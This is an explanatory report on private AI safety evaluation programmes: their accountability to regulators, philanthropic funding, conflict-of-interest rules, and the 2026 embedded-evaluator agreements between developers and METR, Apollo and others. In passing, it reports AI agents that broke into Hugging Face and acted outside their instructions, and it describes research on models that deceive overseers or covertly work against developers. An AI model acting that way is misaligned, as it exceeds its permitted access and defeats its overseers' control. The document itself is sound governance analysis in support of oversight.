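# Privately funded AI safety programmes and their accountability to public regulators

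## What are these programmes, and what does it mean to answer to a regulator?

Much of the testing of advanced AI models for danger takes place outside government. Developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, do a large part of it, and philanthropic foundations pay for another part. Those who do this work decide which dangers to look for, how much danger is too much, and what to publish. In older industries such as medicines and banking, a public regulator settles at least some of those matters. A public regulator is a statutory body that can demand information, set binding rules or impose penalties, and that answers to an elected government and the courts.

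Critics of privately funded AI safety programmes say that they bypass the state. They argue that the programmes leave decisions that affect everyone to people who are not elected and whom ministers cannot dismiss, and that a well-run programme may persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Defenders reply that the state does not yet know how to test AI systems, that somebody has to find out, and that a regulator can later take over the tests, the findings and even the staff. The two views are partly compatible, because a programme can produce knowledge that the state needs and still leave the state unable to act on it.

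### The programmes

A single-issue programme is a safety effort aimed at one kind of danger, with its own money, staff and measures of success. People in public health usually call this a "vertical" programme. An example is a malaria campaign with its own nurses and budget, as opposed to a clinic that treats whoever walks in. In AI, the danger might be biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that deceive their users.

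These efforts differ in who runs them and who pays. The developer's own safety framework is the closest to the models. It is a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such a policy usually combines several single-issue efforts, and the company pays for the tests, runs them and sees the results first.

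Companies also fund safety work jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It spends its members' money on safety research and shared practices.

Outside evaluators test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, and several began with philanthropic money. METR, in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI models can complete unaided. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for models that deceive their overseers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds open tools for studying how models behave, so it is less clearly a single-issue organisation than METR or Apollo.

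### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" is hard to use because nobody is against it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens likened the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister answering to parliament is the familiar case, but the forum can also be a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal.

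The actor first informs the forum about what it did, with data on its procedures and results. It then explains its conduct, and the forum may question whether the information is adequate or the conduct defensible. Next, the forum passes judgement. The actor faces actual or possible consequences, such as a fine, a criminal penalty, a veto or a forced resignation, though sometimes the only consequence is a ruined reputation. Bovens counts judgement and consequences as one stage, but separating them is useful in AI safety because one often occurs without the other.

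Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some call a relation accountable once a forum has heard and debated the actor's account. Bovens argues that a sanction must also be possible, even if nobody ever imposes one, because otherwise the forum is only receiving whatever information the actor chooses to send. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that the actor must believe a sanction is possible. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

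Bovens allows that the forum need not impose the consequence itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An outside evaluator of AI could fill a similar role, finding faults for somebody with legal power to act on. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private assessors of AI systems, divides the labour this way. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what an assessor's findings mean for a product, and the paper argues that independent evaluations cannot deliver accountability without such institutions. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, evaluators of the most advanced models can currently examine them and give warnings but cannot stop anything.

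*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that contain AI as an example in which every step works. Manufacturers must show evidence of safety and efficacy before sale, advisory committees debate in public, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost gives developers' voluntary commitments the lowest of four grades for accountability, arguing that none of Bovens's conditions functions there. Rost acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgement. This one seems slightly harsh about information, since developers publish some and a few let outsiders check it, but it is hard to fault on consequences.

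Bovens distinguishes types of accountability by why the actor gives an account. Accountability is vertical when the forum has formal power to compel an account, as a court does, and horizontal when the actor volunteers one, usually from a sense of moral duty. Most inspectors and ombudsmen fall between the two, because they have few powers of their own but report to a minister or parliament that has more. A developer that invites an evaluator in also fits Bovens's scheme, which mentions voluntary audits. This accountability is horizontal, so the developer can stop giving an account.

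*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses Hoffman and Beato's proposal for "permissionless innovation", under which developers release products without prior approval and dissatisfied customers refuse to deal with them. This makes customers the forum that judges developers, and the paper calls the result an extremely forgiving system. Another defect is that the forum excludes people who are harmed by a model but never bought anything from its developer.

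Bovens wrote about public bodies, so part of his account needs adjusting to fit companies. In a democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to officials. Each group answers to the one that gave it power, and representatives answer to voters at elections. Voters have not delegated power to AI developers. A developer joins this chain only where a law makes it answer to a body already in it, which is why the critics care so much about regulators. Besides popular control, Bovens says accountability serves to restrain the abuse of power and help organisations learn from their mistakes. A private programme might do very well on learning and add nothing to popular control, and much of the quarrel between critics and defenders comes from judging the same programme against different purposes.

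### Independence and transparency

An evaluator can be independent without being accountable, though people often confuse the two. Independence is freedom from control by the party under assessment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for it. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computing power and access to models. They must also be able to repeat their tests and continue their work over the years. An evaluator could meet this standard without having to explain itself to anyone. For example, a laboratory with a large endowment that picked its own targets, kept its results private and appointed its own board would be fully independent but neither transparent nor accountable.

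Transparency means that outsiders can see what an organisation does. Bovens regards it as only a precondition of accountability, because publishing information does not bring it before any particular forum. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone could read the May 2025 version, which some outside observers thought weakened several commitments. But Rost notes that no external body could object to the revision, demand a justification or impose a consequence.

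Accountability can also exist without either of the others. A developer's internal safety team reports to the chief executive, who can question its work and dismiss its head. This arrangement includes all of Bovens's steps, but they happen in private and inside the company whose models the team tests. Calling a body accountable is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies to whom.

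The same distinctions apply to government. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026, citing two former officials, that staff at the federal centre for testing AI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Reporting more directly to an elected president may well make a public body both more accountable and less independent.

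### Five questions to put to a programme

Bovens's account yields five questions that one can put to any safety programme, private or public:

1. Who can demand information?
2. Who sees the full findings?
3. Who sets the standard?
4. Who can impose a consequence?
5. How can the public remove or overrule those who decide?

Disclosure is voluntary unless a regulator has the power to demand information. Access to the full findings is a separate question because an evaluator's report may be redacted, meaning that material is removed before publication, and a forum cannot question what it has not read. Standards matter because whoever writes them decides many cases in advance. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts "formulating and applying normative standards" as part of accountability. Rost cites a finding by METR that developers' policies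 share no common threshold for a dangerous capability, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite verdicts, each correct by its own rules.

Elections are the most obvious way for the public to overrule someone. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, discuss others, such as courts and ombudsmen. They argue that people can contest a company's decisions only if they can organise, no single body holds all the power, and they have information from sources other than the company. Cohen and Suzor have doubts about the consultations that developers run. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, but in such exercises the company chooses the agenda and decides what to do with the answers. Bovens would class this as participation, because it gathers views before a decision and obliges nobody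 to justify the decision afterwards.

Suppose three developers and a foundation pay for a nonprofit, the Pathogen Desk, whose ten scientists test whether new models would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Each developer gives the Desk access to its model for two weeks before release. The Desk sends the developer a full report and publishes a short summary. The developer may remove trade secrets from the summary before it is published. All three developers have promised to delay the release of any model that fails.

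Nobody in this arrangement can demand information, because the Desk sees only what its contract grants and the developer may let the contract lapse. The Desk and the developer see the full findings, while ministers see only the public summary. The Desk's scientists set the standard, but only the developer can delay the model's release. The foundation could stop its grant, but that would punish the Desk, not the developer. Someone the model later harms might sue, but elections don't change who sits on the Desk's board or what counts as a failure.

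Every answer but the one about the standard would change if a statute required developers to give the Desk's full report to a health regulator. Under the same statute, the regulator could ask for more, postpone a release and fine a company that went ahead anyway, and a court could review its decisions. The scientists, the money and the test would stay the same, and the Desk would keep writing the standard until the regulator adopted or replaced it. Private funding alone therefore does not determine whether a programme escapes public control. With the statute but no Desk, the regulator could demand information but would have no test to ask for, which is a small example of the defenders' argument.

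### The public bodies, and why the question is pressing

Four sets of public authorities recur in the AI cases, and only two of them hold binding powers.

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had binding powers since August 2026: it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them.
- California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers in court, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the notices that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm.
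- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no binding powers; under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements and voluntary standards.
- The UK AI Security Institute has none either: ministers set it up without legislation, and Rost points out that it can neither compel a developer to disclose anything nor block a release.

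The European Union and several American states have recently passed laws that bind developers, while the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House completed the testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. A developer may therefore be legally required to answer EU and Californian regulators' questions about a model that it discusses only voluntarily with federal officials.

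The federal government still has some power over AI companies, however. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation into several leading AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator. The law firm expects the commission to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. The commission is using laws that predate the companies' models. These laws let it pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which is different from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

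## Who pays for the programmes, and what does the money decide?

The nonprofits that examine AI models depend mainly on gifts from a few very rich people. The largest donors so far made their fortunes at older technology companies such as Facebook and Skype. The next group of donors will owe its wealth to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the nonprofits examine.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety. It directs money for donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. After an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away $7 billion and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Other donors are joining, and Tuna told Stanford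 PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, that they supplied over $200 million in 2025.

Much of this money goes to causes other than AI. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. It had previously committed $175 million for the year, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The gift makes up about half of the $2 billion, and farm animal welfare and other causes take part of the rest, so AI safety receives at most about half of the total. Its AI safety grants include $36,566,000 awarded in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. The figure comes from grant records cited in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.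 OpenAI called in Redwood and METR after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

Coefficient's share of the field's funding is harder to estimate. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article from 2026, puts its AI safety grants at about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the field's tracked funding. The article's figures may be unreliable, because it later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, which is impossible if that total is $7 billion. It attributes $198 million to Longview Philanthropy and $150 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two other intermediaries.

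This funding could soon look small beside new philanthropic money. The widely repeated estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff added together the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, the wealth of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of it, and the wealth of Anthropic's employees. She then assumed that the owners would spend 10% a year, which comes to $37 billion. Berger's "$40-ish billion" is essentially her figure rounded up.

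Both inputs could be badly wrong. The assets are mostly shares in two companies, whose value may rise or fall a great deal. The spending rate is also a guess. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with Berger in July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that even the wealthy have tended to give away only 1 or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield between $4 billion and $6 billion a year. Reich added that the estimate might equally be far too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the economy within ten years have reason to spend quickly. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, including on disease prevention and what it calls AI resilience.

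The growth has already reached METR, which reported about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, against $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The two totals are not fully comparable, because a commitment may cover several years. In October 2024, for example, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) about $17 million from a group of donors organised by TED, the conference organisation, which is more than its contributions for all of 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in the coming year.

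Developers pay as well, mostly for their own testing, and outside evaluators disagree about whether to take their money. METR accepts none, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price because it thinks evaluation should become an ordinary industry. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers because free work would subsidise private companies. Transluce's appeal to donors, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, put earned revenue at about 20% of the organisation's funding and described plans to grow that into a sustainable business.

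These sums are modest next to public spending in general. Reich pointed out that Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity and that federal, state and local treasuries hold vastly more. Within AI safety, however, private funding can exceed public funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the US National Science Foundation's programme of AI safety research at $10.9 million, less than a third of Coefficient's one grant to Redwood, and Open Philanthropy was a formal partner in that programme too. Berger says that the government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have also struggled to keep staff. He has an interest in saying so, but the problem is plausible for any public body whose best people could work for a developer.

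### How funding shapes the work

A funder can influence research without telling grantees what to find, starting with its choice of which dangers to fund work on. Berger told Smith that Coefficient took up AI about ten years ago because it saw a low probability of a very large effect, and that it also looks for problems others neglect. These criteria are reasonable, but other reasonable people would choose different ones. An excellent team may get no money if the danger it wants to study ranks low on them.

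The funder chooses who does the work, and sometimes creates the organisation it funds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a Coefficient hiring notice from May 2026 that described finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders and starting projects to fill them. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. The article also quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation to which Coefficient had refused $1 million, who complained that there was "effectively one big funder". As a rejected applicant he may be biased, but his complaint describes what happens in any field where the few funders share a view of the problem.

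Renewal matters more than the first grant, because by then the organisation has salaries to pay. According to the same article, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when its expenses were $2.9 million. A large grant booked in one year can easily leave almost no revenue for the next, and nothing in the tax filing suggests that a donor was punishing Redwood. Still, a director who has been through such a year will probably consider what interests the main funder before choosing the next project.

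When the money is philanthropic, this pressure may well work against the developers. The Pathogen Desk, the imaginary nonprofit described earlier, tests whether models help amateurs make viruses. If its scientists found that the models were useless to amateurs, they would weaken the case for their own next grant. If they found serious danger, the foundation would feel that it had been right to fund them, but the developers might not offer their next models for testing. The scientists would therefore feel pulled towards alarm by their need for funding and towards reassurance by their need for access to models, and there is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

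People also move between the organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient for the OpenAI Foundation. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist when he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR now lists him among its staff. These moves spread scarce skills, and a small field would struggle without them. They also mean that a researcher who writes a harsh report may be criticising a future employer or the friends of a future funder.

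Finally, some donors own part of the companies that their grantees assess. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores developers on their safety practices, receives most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and sits on its board as an observer, and that an Anthropic researcher serves on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings. But SaferAI has also repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which one would not expect of an assessor that favoured its funder's investments. The article also reports that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that it found no evidence that he influences Coefficient's grants from his position at Anthropic.

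The coming wave of money would make these individual ties common across the field. TNW argues that the budget for scrutinising AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices, so a crash would cut it just when scrutiny mattered most. This is not yet true of Coefficient, whose money comes mainly from Facebook, but it would be true of a field that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI shares. A donor who plans to give away Anthropic shares will also have less to give if an evaluator's findings delay Anthropic's next model, so even a donor who seeks no personal gain has a charitable reason to hope for mild findings.

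### The conflict-of-interest rules

METR has the strictest rule on donations among the evaluators discussed here. It cannot accept gifts that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct, and it promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove. The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees as long as they made up less than half of its funding and none of the donors were senior decision-makers.

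The current wording still leaves gaps. It is based on who employs the donor, so it does not mention former employees or outside investors who hold the same shares. It also permits free access to models, which METR needs for its work and which a developer can withdraw. Outsiders may also be unable to check every source of money. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding in the information that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. There may be good reasons to protect a donor's privacy, but readers of METR's reports have to trust METR to say when a private donor matters.

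GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, asks staff to recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. When the conflict is strong, they must also keep their opinions to themselves. GovAI takes no money from for-profit organisations, and neither does IAPS, an AI policy think tank. These rules cover companies and individual employees but barely address dependence on a single foundation, although most of GovAI's funding had come from Open Philanthropy when it published its rules. GovAI promises to refuse any gift that might compromise its independence, but it decides for itself which gifts those are.

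Transluce does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy. It tells donors that their gifts allow it to put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. That argument addresses pressure from customers, but not what Transluce would do about a donor with an interest in the result. Apollo, which does take developers' money, has rules better suited to managing conflicts of interest. It refuses pay that depends on its findings, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

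Funders have their own conflict-of-interest rules. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests and to update the list at least once a year. It also barred all staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes a summary of the policy, which covers the people who recommend grants but not the investments of the donors whose money they give away.

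All these rules are private promises. A donor, a journalist or a developer may complain when an organisation breaks one, but no public authority checks that METR has disclosed its conflicts or that GovAI's staff have recused themselves.

### Catastrophic dangers and present harms

Many people who work on discrimination, surveillance and faulty automated decisions think the money is going to the wrong dangers. They argue that talk of catastrophe draws funds, talent and political attention away from people AI systems are harming now. They also think it suits developers to discuss what a future model might do instead of what their current products are doing. In a related criticism, Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that people who judge AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes, such as bias or human extinction,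 treat the agenda as already settled and overlook who settled it.

The usual reply is that catastrophic dangers were neglected, and that adding money to a neglected problem need not take any from another. This seems right about money. AI safety funding would crowd out work on discrimination or surveillance only if the same donors would otherwise have paid for that work, and Coefficient's record suggests that they would have funded more malaria treatment instead. Events have also blurred the distinction between speculative and actual dangers. The risk of AI agents acting outside their instructions sounded speculative when Coefficient began funding work on it, but by July 2026 such behaviour had led to a break-in at a company.

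The reply is weaker for political attention, because a legislature has limited time for AI and few specialist advisers. A well-funded research field can supply witnesses, draft rules and ready-made tests. Campaigners against biased hiring software may have stronger evidence of harm but lack the staff to turn it into a technical standard. Neglect is also partly a matter of judgement. Berger told Smith that Coefficient does not spend more on American democracy because the subject is less neglected than others. By the same reasoning, a funder could pass over present harms because many groups campaign against them, even if few of those groups can afford to test a model.

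### Philanthropy and democratic legitimacy

Even if funders chose exactly the right dangers to work on, there would still be a question about who was entitled to choose. Hall's *Philanthropy, the Nonprofit Sector & the Democratic Dilemma* (2013) describes a tension in American democracy between "voice" and "equality". Citizens are free to spend their money on causes they believe in, but majority rule is supposed to give them an equal say. Rich minorities have sometimes used philanthropy to overwhelm the popular will.

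Reich, whose book *Just Giving* (2018) is the best-known statement of the objection, told Berger in the Asterisk conversation that large-scale philanthropy directs "private assets toward public influence". He sees it as a form of power that citizens should scrutinise rather than be grateful for. Citizens also help to pay for it, because tax relief on donations costs the treasury money. Reich's example was Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said that he also has ideas about education while exercising, but lacks the money to act on them.

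Emma Saunders-Hastings also objects, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), that philanthropy can create unequal relations, in which donors control matters that citizens should settle together or treat recipients as people who don't know their own interests. This objection applies even when the results are good. A foundation might pay for an excellent test of dangerous models and still have decided for everyone which models count as dangerous.

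Berger starts from the giver's freedom. He sees a billionaire's foundation as an extension of ordinary charitable giving, and thinks that Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for private ideas of the good. He also argues that philanthropy can serve people who are overlooked in elections because they do not vote in them, such as children outside the United States who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, or the future residents of houses that a city refuses to build. Reich thought the giver's self-expression could not justify tax subsidies and limited accountability, though he admitted that his theory was not designed for giving across borders.

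Berger's argument about missing voters applies only partly to AI safety. People in Kenya or Brazil have no vote in California, where several leading developers are based, and an accident there could harm them. But it could also harm Californians and other Americans, who do have votes. A funder who acts for these Americans before their representatives have decided anything can claim at most that the political system is slow, not that it leaves them out by design.

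Developers have a weaker claim than foundations to decide for the public. Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", who make policy on behalf of others because a democratic procedure has authorised them, from "agents of democracy", who merely strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. AI companies may become agents of democracy if they are sincere, but they cannot be democratic agents, because nobody has authorised them and they represent only themselves in regulatory talks. States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, and Erman and Furendal think nonprofits with moral authority, and possibly those with expert authority, might one day receive a similar mandate for AI. An evaluator such as METR could conceivably qualify, but it would first need the mandate, which expertise alone does not confer.

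### What public adoption or rejection would look like

Reich would keep foundations because they can pay for experiments that take decades, which politicians thinking about the next election and companies thinking about the next few quarters are not good at funding. Foundations can gather evidence about what works and present the successes to the public, which may choose to adopt them. He says philanthropy should "audition" for legitimacy in this way. Berger defends AI safety funding in a similar way. He told Smith that philanthropy can "fund these public goods before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators might later hire the experts it has trained.

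There are signs that public bodies are trying out work developed with philanthropic money. METR has a technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and it names Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders. Under full adoption, a legislature or regulator would write a test into binding rules, pay for it out of public funds, and be free to change it against the wishes of its inventors. The philanthropists would then have lost control of their experiment, as Reich's theory requires for it to count as a success.

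Rejection is harder to picture than adoption. When a foundation tries out a curriculum in public schools, the school board can end the experiment by refusing to continue it. But AI models and the nonprofits that test them are privately controlled. If legislators voted down a bill that made a test compulsory, the funder could keep paying for the test and developers could keep choosing whether to take it, so rejection would leave more control in private hands than adoption would. A regulator could reject a private test more meaningfully by announcing that passing it would not count as evidence that a developer had obeyed the law. To do so, the regulator would need binding powers and enough expertise of its own to explain what was wrong with the test.

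Reich also warns that a philanthropist who tries to change public policy runs a greater risk of acting as a plutocrat. This applies here because private groups may both develop a form of oversight and press legislators to adopt it, as the nonprofit Fathom did when it sponsored a Californian law on private assessors. Philanthropists also fund the press. Asterisk, which hosted the debate between Reich and Berger, discloses funding from Coefficient, which is also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. This does not make their journalism unsound. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from directly covering that company, and some evaluators have no written rule as strict. But the case for private oversight is less convincing when its funders also help to pay the journalists who assess it.

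Privately funded recommendations can still be unfair when they are adopted. In 1910 the Carnegie Foundation published the Flexner Report, which recommended concentrating American medical education in university-based schools and closing those it judged substandard. The reforms that followed raised the standard of training, but they also closed most of the schools that had trained Black doctors or admitted women, and the people excluded had no vote on the changes.

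Berger's claim about timing needs to be checked separately, because "before the government is ready" sets no end date. A funder could state in advance which tests it plans to hand over, to which public body and by what date, and later report how many of the people it trained went to work for regulators. The three people whose moves are described above went to a developer, a developer's foundation and another nonprofit. Three careers are far too few to support a conclusion, but if most of the others make similar moves, philanthropy will have built the expertise that governments lack and kept it outside government.

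## What do the agreements between developers and outside evaluators allow?

Even an evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, depends on them for everything it studies. Outsiders need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or read its training records, and that permission comes with conditions. For several years, outsiders mostly tested early versions of models before release, a practice that OpenAI traces back to GPT-4. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems.

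### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also proposed that leading developers take in outside evaluators and mentioned METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same access as its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day, promising "employee-like access", a phrase critics later quoted back at him.

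The phrase has no settled meaning. Employees can usually read the company's internal chat and code and ask colleagues about recent problems, but few can see everything. The agreements that followed differ considerably in how much of this access they give evaluators.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

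1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The dangers listed are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
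4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that management acts on them.

The National Law Review, a legal news publication, notes that the accord is voluntary, names no agency to supervise the companies and provides for no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also doesn't settle who counts as an independent auditor, what an auditor should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. For now, the reports go no higher than the company's own directors. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

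The accord requires less than Altman pledged, since almost any independent assessment of a company's controls would satisfy the third layer. In November, OpenAI presented its new programme as support for its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had left out the September pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he accepted that the programme plausibly met the accord but argued that it fell short of the pledge.

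### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a source cited in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a later Reuters story carried by CNA.

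Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks that a model won't do what its developers intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This may help the six as much as the laptops do, because staff who know where the problems are can save an outsider weeks of reading.

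METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope and limits of its access.

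According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic also expects evaluators to have suitable expertise and to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. METR meets these requirements, although it relies on free use of developers' models, which Anthropic evidently does not count as funding. Anthropic itself chooses the evaluators and decides whether they meet the requirements, and experts have raised this as a concern about both companies.

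METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic's right of approval covers the review's verdict as well as details about the weapons, which there are good reasons to handle carefully. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio some reason to make that review favourable, even if nobody at either organisation thinks of it that way.

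Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomed the agreement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

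Anthropic could answer Krell's criticism by admitting more people, but a larger team would still lack the authority of bank examiners. Examiners work for the regulator, which decides whom to send, reads the whole report and can punish the bank. METR's six researchers work for a nonprofit and are on site at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

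Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful for safety, but it is closer to consultancy than to an assessment on the public's behalf.

The agreements differ in length and scope. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR may set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

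Apollo's terms on access are more detailed. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That last condition is welcome but difficult to check, because Apollo would have to see a withheld document to know whether OpenAI had a permitted reason for withholding it.

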